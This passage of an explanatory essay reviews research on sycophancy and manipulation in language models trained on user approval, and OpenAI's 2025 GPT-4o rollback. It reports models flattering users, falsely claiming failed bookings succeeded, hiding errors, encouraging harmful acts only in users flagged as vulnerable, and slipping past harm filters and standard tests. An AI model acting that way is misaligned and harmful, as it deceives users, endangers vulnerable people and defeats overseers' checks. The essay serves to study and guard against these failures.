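Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy appears before preference training. They tested three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, and another how often it sided with the user's opinions. The third looked for excessive validation and similar behaviour in personal advice. The table shows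 each model's sycophancy score, in percent, before and after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Sycophancy in personal advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Across all nine, the average change was about +0.3. Supervised fine-tuning raised the models' scores on personal advice by much more, 27 to 35 points.

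The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues predict that sycophancy will grow only where the reward favours agreement, which they found on a minority of prompts, so one would expect mixed results. Yang and colleagues also measured how closely answers in the preference data matched a pattern in each model's internal activity that they had linked to sycophancy. In all three model families, the preferred answers matched it more closely on average than the rejected ones.

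Older human preferences may also have entered through the supervised data, because AI models that had been through preference training wrote much of it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also didn't study a company training on its own users' clicks, which is where Shapira and colleagues' conjecture would apply most directly.

Still, replacing human preferences may not solve the problem. After preference training, OLMo 3 went through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and its rate of siding with users' opinions rose by another 11.7 points, far more than preference training had added.

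### Agreement about people's own lives

A quarrel often contains no false statement to correct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) therefore studies what it calls social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image.

In one study, researchers gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions. They measured how often the models affirmed the user's action, counting only responses that clearly affirmed or rejected it. The models affirmed the action in 51% of the Reddit cases and 47% of the potentially harmful ones.

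The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but its charts show differences in percentage points, not relative increases. On the advice questions, people affirmed the action 39% of the time and models did so "48% more", or about 87% of the time, more than twice the human rate. A relative increase of 48% would put the models' average at 58%, but the lowest bar in the chart is at 77%, 38 points above the human rate, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. The headline 49 also appears to be in points, since it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47.

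Three details make the comparison less stark. The 87% covers only the roughly 885 of 3,027 advice questions on which a typical model gave a clear verdict. The human answers came from professional columnists and popular Reddit replies, which may be blunter than what most people would tell a friend. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was 0% by design, because the researchers chose posts whose writers the community had condemned.

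Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post, then read a response that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot. The table shows the effect of the supportive version compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

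| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person. Those who had read the critical responses apologised or admitted fault 75% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had read the supportive responses. The supportive responses mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the difference.

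Yet people rated the supportive responses 9–15% higher for quality. They also trusted the supportive AI more, by 6–8% for competence and 6–9% for moral integrity, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair". Telling participants that a response came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence. These results come from survey ratings rather than clicks, but if users' clicks also favor supportive responses, their feedback will contain the bias that Shapira and colleagues describe.

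The experiments don't show how a flattering chatbot compares with a balanced one. In the third experiment, where participants discussed real conflicts, one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint of the same study). A participant who had behaved well could still have been assigned the critical chatbot, so the experiment shows that people move towards a chatbot's verdict, but not which group ended up with the more accurate view. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of distorted judgment, because they came from posts that other people had already read, and those readers had found the writer at fault.

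Flattery may also matter less for other decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots did not polarise people's choices, even when designed to be more sycophantic than any ordinary model tested.

### Are current models less sycophantic?

Cheng and colleagues tested their models between March and August 2025, and newer models do well on simple tests. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), three small and mid-sized models from OpenAI and Anthropic had sycophancy rates at or near 0% on short probes, such as an objection to a correct answer. The paper attributes this to the probes having become too easy. But in a test with ten prompts about personal conflicts, one of the same models, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the user's framing half the time.

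Longer arguments reveal much more. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had an AI play a user who was wrong and who wrote a new challenge after each reply, for up to 25 turns. A model "collapsed" if it asserted the false claim or stereotype as a general truth. The table shows the share of 100 conversations of each kind in which the model had collapsed after 5 and 25 turns.

| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
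|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The false-fact figures include some cases (2–8%) in which the model was already wrong before any pressure. But most collapses weren't due to ignorance. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model and the type of question.

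Few people would argue for 25 turns, so the final figures describe behavior under extreme pressure. The five-turn results are more relevant to ordinary use, and they are still poor. They also depend on the AI playing the user, Claude Sonnet 5. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed script, DeepSeek's five-turn collapse rate on false facts fell from 50% to 20%. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own, but a human annotator agreed with 88% of its verdicts in a sample.

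Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic. Models weakened their position after 44.3% of them, compared with 21.6% of plain objections and 20.0% of appeals to logic. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so the timing of each tactic may explain some of the difference. Still, the result is concerning for relationship advice, where users are often upset.

Sycophancy shows little sign of falling steadily from one model generation to the next. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that every model gave users more reasons for their view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Gemini's average sycophancy score changed only slightly, rising from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then falling to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

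### When a user rightly wants warmth

Agreement is sometimes correct. A model should change its answer when a user points out a real mistake, and it should tell a user who has behaved well that she has. Training the model to disagree more often would make it worse in both cases. Users also sometimes need comfort. If a user's father has just died and she says she should have visited him more often, she probably doesn't want the model to assess whether that is true.

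Sycophancy tests can miss this distinction. The personal-advice test that Yang and colleagues used counts emotional validation, indirect advice and failure to challenge the user's assumptions as sycophancy. A model that comforts a grieving user could therefore get a worse score for a good answer. Cheng and colleagues measured whether models endorsed what the user had done, which is closer to the problem, but they note that endorsement isn't always harmful in everyday advice. In their preprint, they add that the ideal response varies between people and cultures.

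An answer's tone is separate from what it endorses. "It makes sense that you're hurt" acknowledges a feeling, while "a real friend would have turned up" judges someone who isn't there to explain. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the verdict in a response affected whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends, but making the response warmer had no significant effect. A chatbot could therefore presumably be kind to the woman with the unreliable friend and still ask what the friend has been going through.

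Training a model for warmth can also make it more agreeable. Tang and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained models to be warmer and found that they became more likely to validate users' false beliefs, especially when the user expressed emotion. Measures of sentiment won't detect this, because supportive answers sound positive whether or not they validate a false belief. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking at how soon validation appears, how strong it is, and how much of the answer it takes up before the chatbot moves on.

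Raters could score an answer's comfort and its judgment separately, which would let a developer reward kindness without also rewarding a one-sided verdict. A thumbs-up combines the two in a single rating. If an answer that sides with a woman against her friend both comforts her and convinces her that the friend is to blame, her click rewards both effects.

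## When the model learns to influence the person giving feedback

An answer can get a thumbs-up by helping the user or by making the user think it has helped, and training rewards both equally. Flattery is the simplest way to win approval without helping, but a model can also learn to lie, leave out bad news or steer users towards whatever makes them easier to please.

### Where approval and benefit come apart

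Users may approve of an answer because they can't see what happened. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to book a restaurant table for Friday. The booking system is down, but the chatbot tells him the table is booked, and he clicks thumbs-up.

The harm may also come after the user has given feedback. A student with an exam in a month asks a chatbot whether she can leave her revision until the weekend before, and it tells her she'll be fine. She is relieved and clicks thumbs-up, though she won't know whether the advice was good until she takes the exam.

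Finally, an answer can change what the user wants. The woman whose friend keeps cancelling starts out hoping to save the friendship. After weeks of hearing that she deserves better, she wants to end it, and she gives a thumbs-up to a draft message that does so.

A booking record would show that the confirmation was false, and an exam mark would show that the advice was bad. Waiting for a later rating doesn't settle the friendship case, because the person giving that rating has changed.

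### Training on nothing but thumbs

Williams and colleagues studied what happens when a developer trains a model only on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The current model talks to simulated users for one or two exchanges.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
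4. KTO updates the model on these labels, and the new version returns to step 1.

The conversations came from a pool of about 128,000 invented situations in four settings.

| Setting | What raised the rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk with users drawn to drugs, theft or violence | Support for the harmful wish | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking, where the booking tool always failed out of the user's sight | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, talk the user out of booking or carry on as if nothing had failed |
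| Advice on risky acts | Taking the risk and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's position | To endorse even extreme views |

The original model behaved well except in some of its advice on risky acts. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated transplant patient asked whether it was safe to miss a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The trained model suggested taking a break. The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling wonderful, and the conversation ended long before any consequences could appear.

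As with Composer's broken tool calls, the model didn't need to plan any of this. Some of what it learned also carried over to other settings. For example, a model trained only on risky advice later lied about bookings.

### Two users in a hundred

In these runs, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. This is a reasonable assumption for bookings, since nobody could see the failed attempt, but most people seeking help with an addiction don't want encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning that they rewarded such encouragement. The other 98% gave higher ratings to supportive but honest advice. The model could also read notes about each user, like those in a chatbot's memory. These notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

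The trained model behaved harmfully with the 2%. With the other 98%, it behaved appropriately or much as before, according to Carroll (2024) in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study. Williams and colleagues tested the model with two versions of Mateo, a chef who had shouted at his staff and his wife and wanted to control his anger. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and advised him to assert his dominance.

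A small group can have this effect because the model can treat users differently. For example, vulnerable users might rate harmful answers 9 and careful ones 5, while everyone else rates harmful answers 2 and careful ones 8.

| Behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Careful with everyone | 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.94 |
| Harmful with everyone | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14 |
| Harmful only with the vulnerable | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02 |

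Targeting gets the best average, though only by 0.08. Selecting extreme ratings can magnify that small advantage. If a developer ranked all users' conversations together and took the top sixteenth (6.25%) as positive examples, and the vulnerable 2% of users gave the highest ratings, those users would supply about a third of the examples.

Deleting the word "gullible" from the notes wouldn't solve the problem. In follow-up runs where half the users were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them by an arbitrary trait, such as preferring red to blue. When there were no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, it relied on what users wrote next. In that setup, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others, so it misjudged many people.

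Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on most raters, but not ones tailored to an individual. Raters who chat with the model, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, are less protected.

### Why the safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training. This reduced the harm only slightly, even when it made up 75% of the total data. The model learned how to behave in general from the safety examples, but the ratings still rewarded harmful answers to particular users.

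They then used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a plain instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and it failed in two ways.

In therapy-style talk and politics, the filter caught most harmful conversations. The model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through, apparently because the more indulgent of two acceptable answers tended to get the higher rating. In booking and risky advice, the filter missed subtler manipulation. It stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model began to discourage people from booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but was worried about reading subtitles. The model agreed that subtitles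 could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning that the booking system had failed.

The filter had the error message and explicit instructions that hiding errors was deceptive. GPT-4o-mini is a weak judge by current standards, and a better one would surely catch more. But Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because the ratings keep rewarding any manipulation the filter misses.

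Standard tests also gave little warning. The table shows scores on two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test. Higher scores are worse on all three. One sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The other measures whether the model's comments on a piece of work depend on the user's attitude to that work.

| Model | Sycophancy, quiz | Sycophancy, comments | Toxicity |
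|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Risky advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original, because the tests didn't include the notes that triggered its harmful behaviour and so measured only how it treats everyone else. The booking model's scores didn't change, since the tests don't involve hidden errors. Adding safety data arguably made the tests a worse warning of harm, because all three scores improved while the model went on encouraging harmful behaviour.

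### Do the simulated users matter?

One objection is that Williams and colleagues built the problem into the experiment. They instructed simulated users to reward harmful answers, then found that training produced harmful answers. The booking tool never worked, and simulated users who took foolish risks always enjoyed them. The researchers acknowledge that some of this is unrealistic, but say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. They add that the 2% result requires only a small minority of real users to give this kind of feedback.

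That is a good answer to the objection that most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging addiction, but it is less convincing as a forecast. The simulated users rated every reply and followed their instructions consistently, whereas real users rarely rate anything, and a developer would normally combine their ratings with other rewards. The model's skill at distinguishing between users and the poor performance of the safeguards are more informative, because the instructions didn't guarantee either result.

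Another objection is that we can learn little about current models from an 8-billion-parameter one released in 2024. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the result wasn't unique to Llama. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. More capable models should also be better at noticing who is vulnerable, although their developers have stronger safeguards. Kongsilp's 2026 simulation, in which customers thanked an agent for changes it had never made, supports the booking result but doesn't test whether models target vulnerable users.

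Experiments with real users would be expensive, and training a chatbot to encourage real people's addictions would be hard to justify. Williams and colleagues cited a study of less dangerous tasks as evidence from real people, but problems with that study have since emerged.

### Persuading raters of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. Their models either answered questions about long passages and gave an argument for each answer, or wrote short programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows the effect of RLHF.

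| Task and source of reward | Answers that people approved | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved, so the higher approval was mostly undeserved. The trained models invented more believable evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

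In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported serious faults. The code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text, and the reward models didn't receive the passages at all. Training under these conditions can teach a model to sound right but can hardly teach it to answer correctly. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

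When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer Llama model, RLHF with the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They didn't retest the other two setups or repeat the human evaluations. Wen's team replied that they had deliberately limited the information because human judges often have to work with limited information too, but their original paper didn't mention that the passages had been cut.

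The human results still show that people can become worse at spotting a model's mistakes after it is trained on a flawed reward, but they are poor evidence that competent RLHF usually has this effect. This also weakens the support Williams and colleagues drew from the study. Carroll, who co-led their work and co-wrote the critique, still thinks training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The critique distinguishes paid raters from users and accepts that training on user feedback has misled people in real products.

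### What real users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about users. The study used an automated, privacy-preserving system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgments with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships.

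In separate data from users who had given feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms received a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the more harmful response to an invented prompt higher. Real feedback therefore contains signals that could train the behaviour seen in the simulations.

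About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. That is well below 2%, but a service with a million conversations a day would have more than 3,000 of them. But not all of those users would reward bad advice, and the study doesn't show that training on their ratings made Claude behave differently towards them. Problematic conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the people choosing to give feedback had changed.

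### Rating an answer after seeing its consequences

If immediate approval is misleading, a developer can ask for the rating later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a faster version, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the person or model giving feedback first sees a simulated outcome.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the shop's models has it. In the study's scoring, buying the cheapest suitable product is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1 and buying nothing is worth 0. The chatbot falsely says that one television is 8K, and the shopper is 90% sure that this is true. Before it arrives, she expects a value of

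0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

An honest answer would lead her to buy nothing, which has a value of 0, so her immediate rating favours the lie. Once she learns that the television isn't 8K, the lie is worth −1, so her hindsight rating favours the honest answer. The simulator must not base the outcome on the chatbot's claims, or the same lie could corrupt the hindsight rating too. Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator can still work if it is independent of those claims, because the chatbot then gains nothing by distorting the shopper's expectations.

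Researchers trained one version of Llama 3 on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, with a language model supplying both kinds. Then 200 people each used one of the two versions to shop for products that met an assigned requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before seeing the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
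| Actual value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they saw the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have no reason to prefer the one that gave much better advice. The hindsight version also did better on general tests of truthfulness, although its training had involved only shopping.

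Shopping is a favourable case because the simulator can look up whether a television is 8K. Participants were also choosing products they didn't really need. The simulator can't look up how a friendship will turn out. If it wrongly predicted that most people would be happier without unreliable friends, it would simulate good outcomes for bad advice. Keeping the simulator separate removes the reward for deceiving the user, but it doesn't correct the simulator's mistakes about the world.

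### Longer-term measures and changed wishes

Measuring real outcomes avoids the simulator's mistakes. A program can check that a booking exists, a shop can count returned goods, and a developer can ask users a month later whether advice helped. But these measures are slower, and many users won't reply to the developer's question.

Training on long-term ratings may also create a new problem, because a model rewarded for how the user feels next month has a month to influence her. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but the training was too unstable to be a good test. They expect any manipulation to become more effective as methods for training on long conversations improve.

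Suppose the woman with the unreliable friend would at first rate saving the friendship 8 out of 10 and ending it 2. After a month of one-sided advice, she would rate saving it 3 and ending it 9. A model trained on her final rating gets an 8 if it helps her save the friendship as she first wanted, and a 9 if it persuades her to end the friendship and then helps her do that. The model therefore gets a higher reward for changing her mind, whether or not she is better off.

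Using her original wishes as the standard would prevent this, but it would also penalise a chatbot that helped her realise the friend was treating her badly. People often change their minds for good reasons. Williams and colleagues doubt that any existing proposal solves this problem without unrealistic assumptions. Their own experiment doesn't test the problem well, because conversations of one or two exchanges can't show a lasting change in anyone's preferences.

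Sharma and colleagues suggest asking instead whether a judgment is authentic to the person's own deeper values. In the quarrel, a chatbot might ask what she values in the friendship instead of declaring the friend "toxic". This is a sensible aim, but a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They found some evidence in users' regret. Some users had sent messages written by the AI and later felt that the words weren't really theirs. But someone whose wishes have changed completely may feel no regret, so a low regret rate can't rule out the most successful manipulation.

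For these reasons, long-term ratings seem safer as a check on a model than as its main reward. A developer could record what users want at the start, ask again later, and have independent raters review cases where the answer has changed, without rewarding the model for the change.

### When people rate dishonestly

Some users may give misleading ratings on purpose, perhaps to make a public model behave badly or to promote a cause. Williams and colleagues warn that feedback could teach a model to behave harmfully only with users who fit a particular profile, which general tests would be unlikely to detect.

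A developer can limit how much one account counts, look for coordinated ratings, and have trained raters check a random sample before using the data. The developer can also keep earlier versions of the model in order to undo a bad update. But a filter that removes unusual ratings will also remove some honest minority opinions, and a limit on each account won't stop someone who controls many accounts. Checks for dishonesty also won't catch ratings from a vulnerable user who sincerely likes bad advice.

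## Checking a retrained model before release

A developer can check a retrained model for flattery, deception and other faults before most people use it. OpenAI ran several kinds of checks on its April 2025 update to GPT-4o but still released a sycophantic model. It then published two unusually frank accounts of what it had tested and how it had weighed the results.

### How the GPT-4o update got through

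When OpenAI prepares an update to ChatGPT, it tests many small changes to the training separately, then combines them and tests the resulting model. The April update included changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

The combined model generally did well in offline evaluation, which tests a model on stored prompts before users see it. A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. The company's expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy either, though some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

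The update had good numbers, but a few people were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, and a week later said that decision was wrong.

OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday and began rolling the model back on Monday 28 April.

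### What OpenAI established about the cause

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Readers could easily take this to mean that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had caused the failure. The second account, published three days later, was more careful about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", though it was definite about what the update contained, how the checks had turned out and why it had launched the update.

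According to that assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the changes may have contributed to the problem in combination. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift. It had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. To measure each change's contribution, the company would have had to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time. Neither account includes such a comparison.

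An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the careful answer to the woman with the unreliable friend earns 0.5 more reward than the partisan one, and three changes each shift the balance by 0.2 towards the partisan answer. If the old model wrote each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the exact solution for RLHF gives these results:

| Changes included | Careful answer's lead in reward | Partisan answers after training |
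|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 | 0.7% |
| Any one | +0.3 | 5% |
| Any two | +0.1 | 27% |
| All three | −0.1 | 73% |

A developer who tested each change separately would see partisan answers 5% of the time and might reasonably accept that rate. To discover the 73% rate, the developer would have to test the combined model for partisanship.

### What each check can find

In an offline evaluation, the old and retrained versions of a model answer the same prompts, so any difference beyond chance comes from the model. These tests are fast enough for Cursor to include in its five-hour cycle. But they find only faults that someone thought to test for and the grader can recognise. OpenAI's tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and a model could do well on those while siding with users more often.

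Stored prompts also keep the user's half of the conversation fixed, so a model can pass the tests despite a fault that develops as the user and the model respond to each other. OpenAI cautioned in a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its alignment tests didn't establish reliability across settings.

Expert testers can notice a fault that nobody has written a test for, but they hold few conversations, so they can easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1 conversation in 10,000, the chance that it appears even once in 1,000 conversations is under 10%. Testers are much more likely to notice a common fault, as some of OpenAI's testers may have done.

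A developer can also measure what testers suspect. If testers think a new model takes the user's side more often, raters can judge answers from both versions without knowing which version wrote them. By the formula given below for rare harms, detecting a rise in one-sided answers from 20% to 35% requires about 135 answers from each version. Rating them all would take one rater roughly a day. OpenAI could have run this test instead of simply trusting or overruling the testers' hunch.

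A/B tests try the new version on real users with real problems. Because the software randomly assigns people to the old or new version, the developer can attribute a difference between the groups to the new version. These tests are good at finding faults that quickly annoy people, such as slow replies or needless refusals. They are much worse at finding harm that appears after the test ends or that affects someone other than the user, such as a friend.

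In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and pauses at each stage to look for problems. This limits how many people a bad update can reach. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a pause at 1% would have confined the sycophantic model to about 5 million users. But the pause has to be long enough for the fault to show. OpenAI completed its rollout on the second day and recognised the problem on the fourth day.

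Monitoring continues after release and can catch unusual uses and slow changes that earlier checks missed, but by then the fault has affected people. A rollback restores the previous model, provided the developer has kept it. It doesn't undo what users did on the bad model's advice, such as sending a message. The clicks that the bad version received also stay in the feedback data unless the developer removes them, and the next round of training could learn the same flattery from them.

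### Faults that users like

Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's conversations are about personal problems, and a new version takes the user's side in them more often. Approval of these answers rises from 70% to 80%, while approval of all the others stays at 75%. Overall approval goes from

0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 70% = 74.5%

to

0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 80% = 75.5%

The retrained model differs from the previous one only in the fault, yet users in the A/B test approve of it more. Adding more users to the test would only make the developer more confident that approval had risen, because the rise is real.

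OpenAI's test was also weak because its A/B measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had been trained partly on the same kind of click. A model trained to get thumbs-up clicks should get more of them, so a good result on this measure may show only that the training worked. OpenAI also looks at side-by-side choices and patterns of use. These weren't necessarily part of the new reward, but Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that they can share its bias towards supportive answers.

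The random assignment is still useful if the developer measures something other than approval. The developer could draw a random sample of personal-advice answers from each group and have raters check whether each answer accounts for the other person's side. It could also ask users again after they have seen the outcome, as Liang and colleagues did with shoppers.

### How many conversations does a rare harm require?

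One-sided advice may be common enough to measure in a few hundred answers. Other harms are much rarer. Suppose a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking an essential medicine in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a new version does so in 2. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this rise (the test's power) and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of conversations needed in each group is

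n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates of harm. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, n is about 235,000.

At that size, the developer should find about 24 harmful conversations in the old version's group and 47 in the new one's. Two identical versions would often differ by seven or so through chance alone, so the gap stands out. With 10,000 conversations in each group, the expected counts would be 1 and 2, which would tell the developer almost nothing. The requirement shrinks quickly for more common harms and grows for smaller changes:

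| Old rate → new rate | Labelled conversations in each group |
|---|---|
| 100 → 200 in 10,000 | 2,300 |
| 10 → 20 in 10,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 → 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 → 1.5 in 10,000 | 785,000 |

A service as large as ChatGPT has plenty of conversations, but someone has to label them. Labeling the 470,000 conversations in the two groups would take one person about four years of full-time work at a minute each.

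An LLM judge is much faster, but when a harm is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. Suppose the harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations with the old version and 2 in 10,000 with the new one. If the judge catches every harmful conversation and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, it would flag about 11 in 10,000 conversations from the old version and 12 in 10,000 from the new one. Telling these rates apart takes about 1.8 million conversations from each version.

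People can fix this by rereading the conversations the judge flags, which would be only about 540 of the original 470,000. Rereading doesn't recover the harms the judge missed, so if it missed half, the developer would need twice as many conversations.

When the developer knows where to look for a harm, a targeted offline test needs far fewer samples than a test on ordinary traffic. Suppose the harm arises only when users ask about stopping a medicine, which happens in 1 conversation in 1,000, and its rate in those conversations rises from 10% to 20% after retraining. About 200 test prompts for each version are enough to detect the increase, less than a thousandth of the number needed in ordinary traffic. Large samples of real conversations are therefore most valuable for harms that nobody has listed in advance.

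But the 20% would be a badly misleading estimate of how often ordinary users are harmed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* contains a similar caution about the company's deliberately difficult tests, which it built around cases its existing models handled poorly.

### Which promises has OpenAI kept?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B results looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase, and explain even subtle updates and their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

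The sycophancy tests are the easiest to confirm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on that model's safety testing, gives these offline scores, where lower is better:

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, main model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. Compared with GPT-4o, the main GPT-5 model was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying users. In April, OpenAI lacked evidence like this, which comes from real conversations and doesn't depend on whether users liked the answers.

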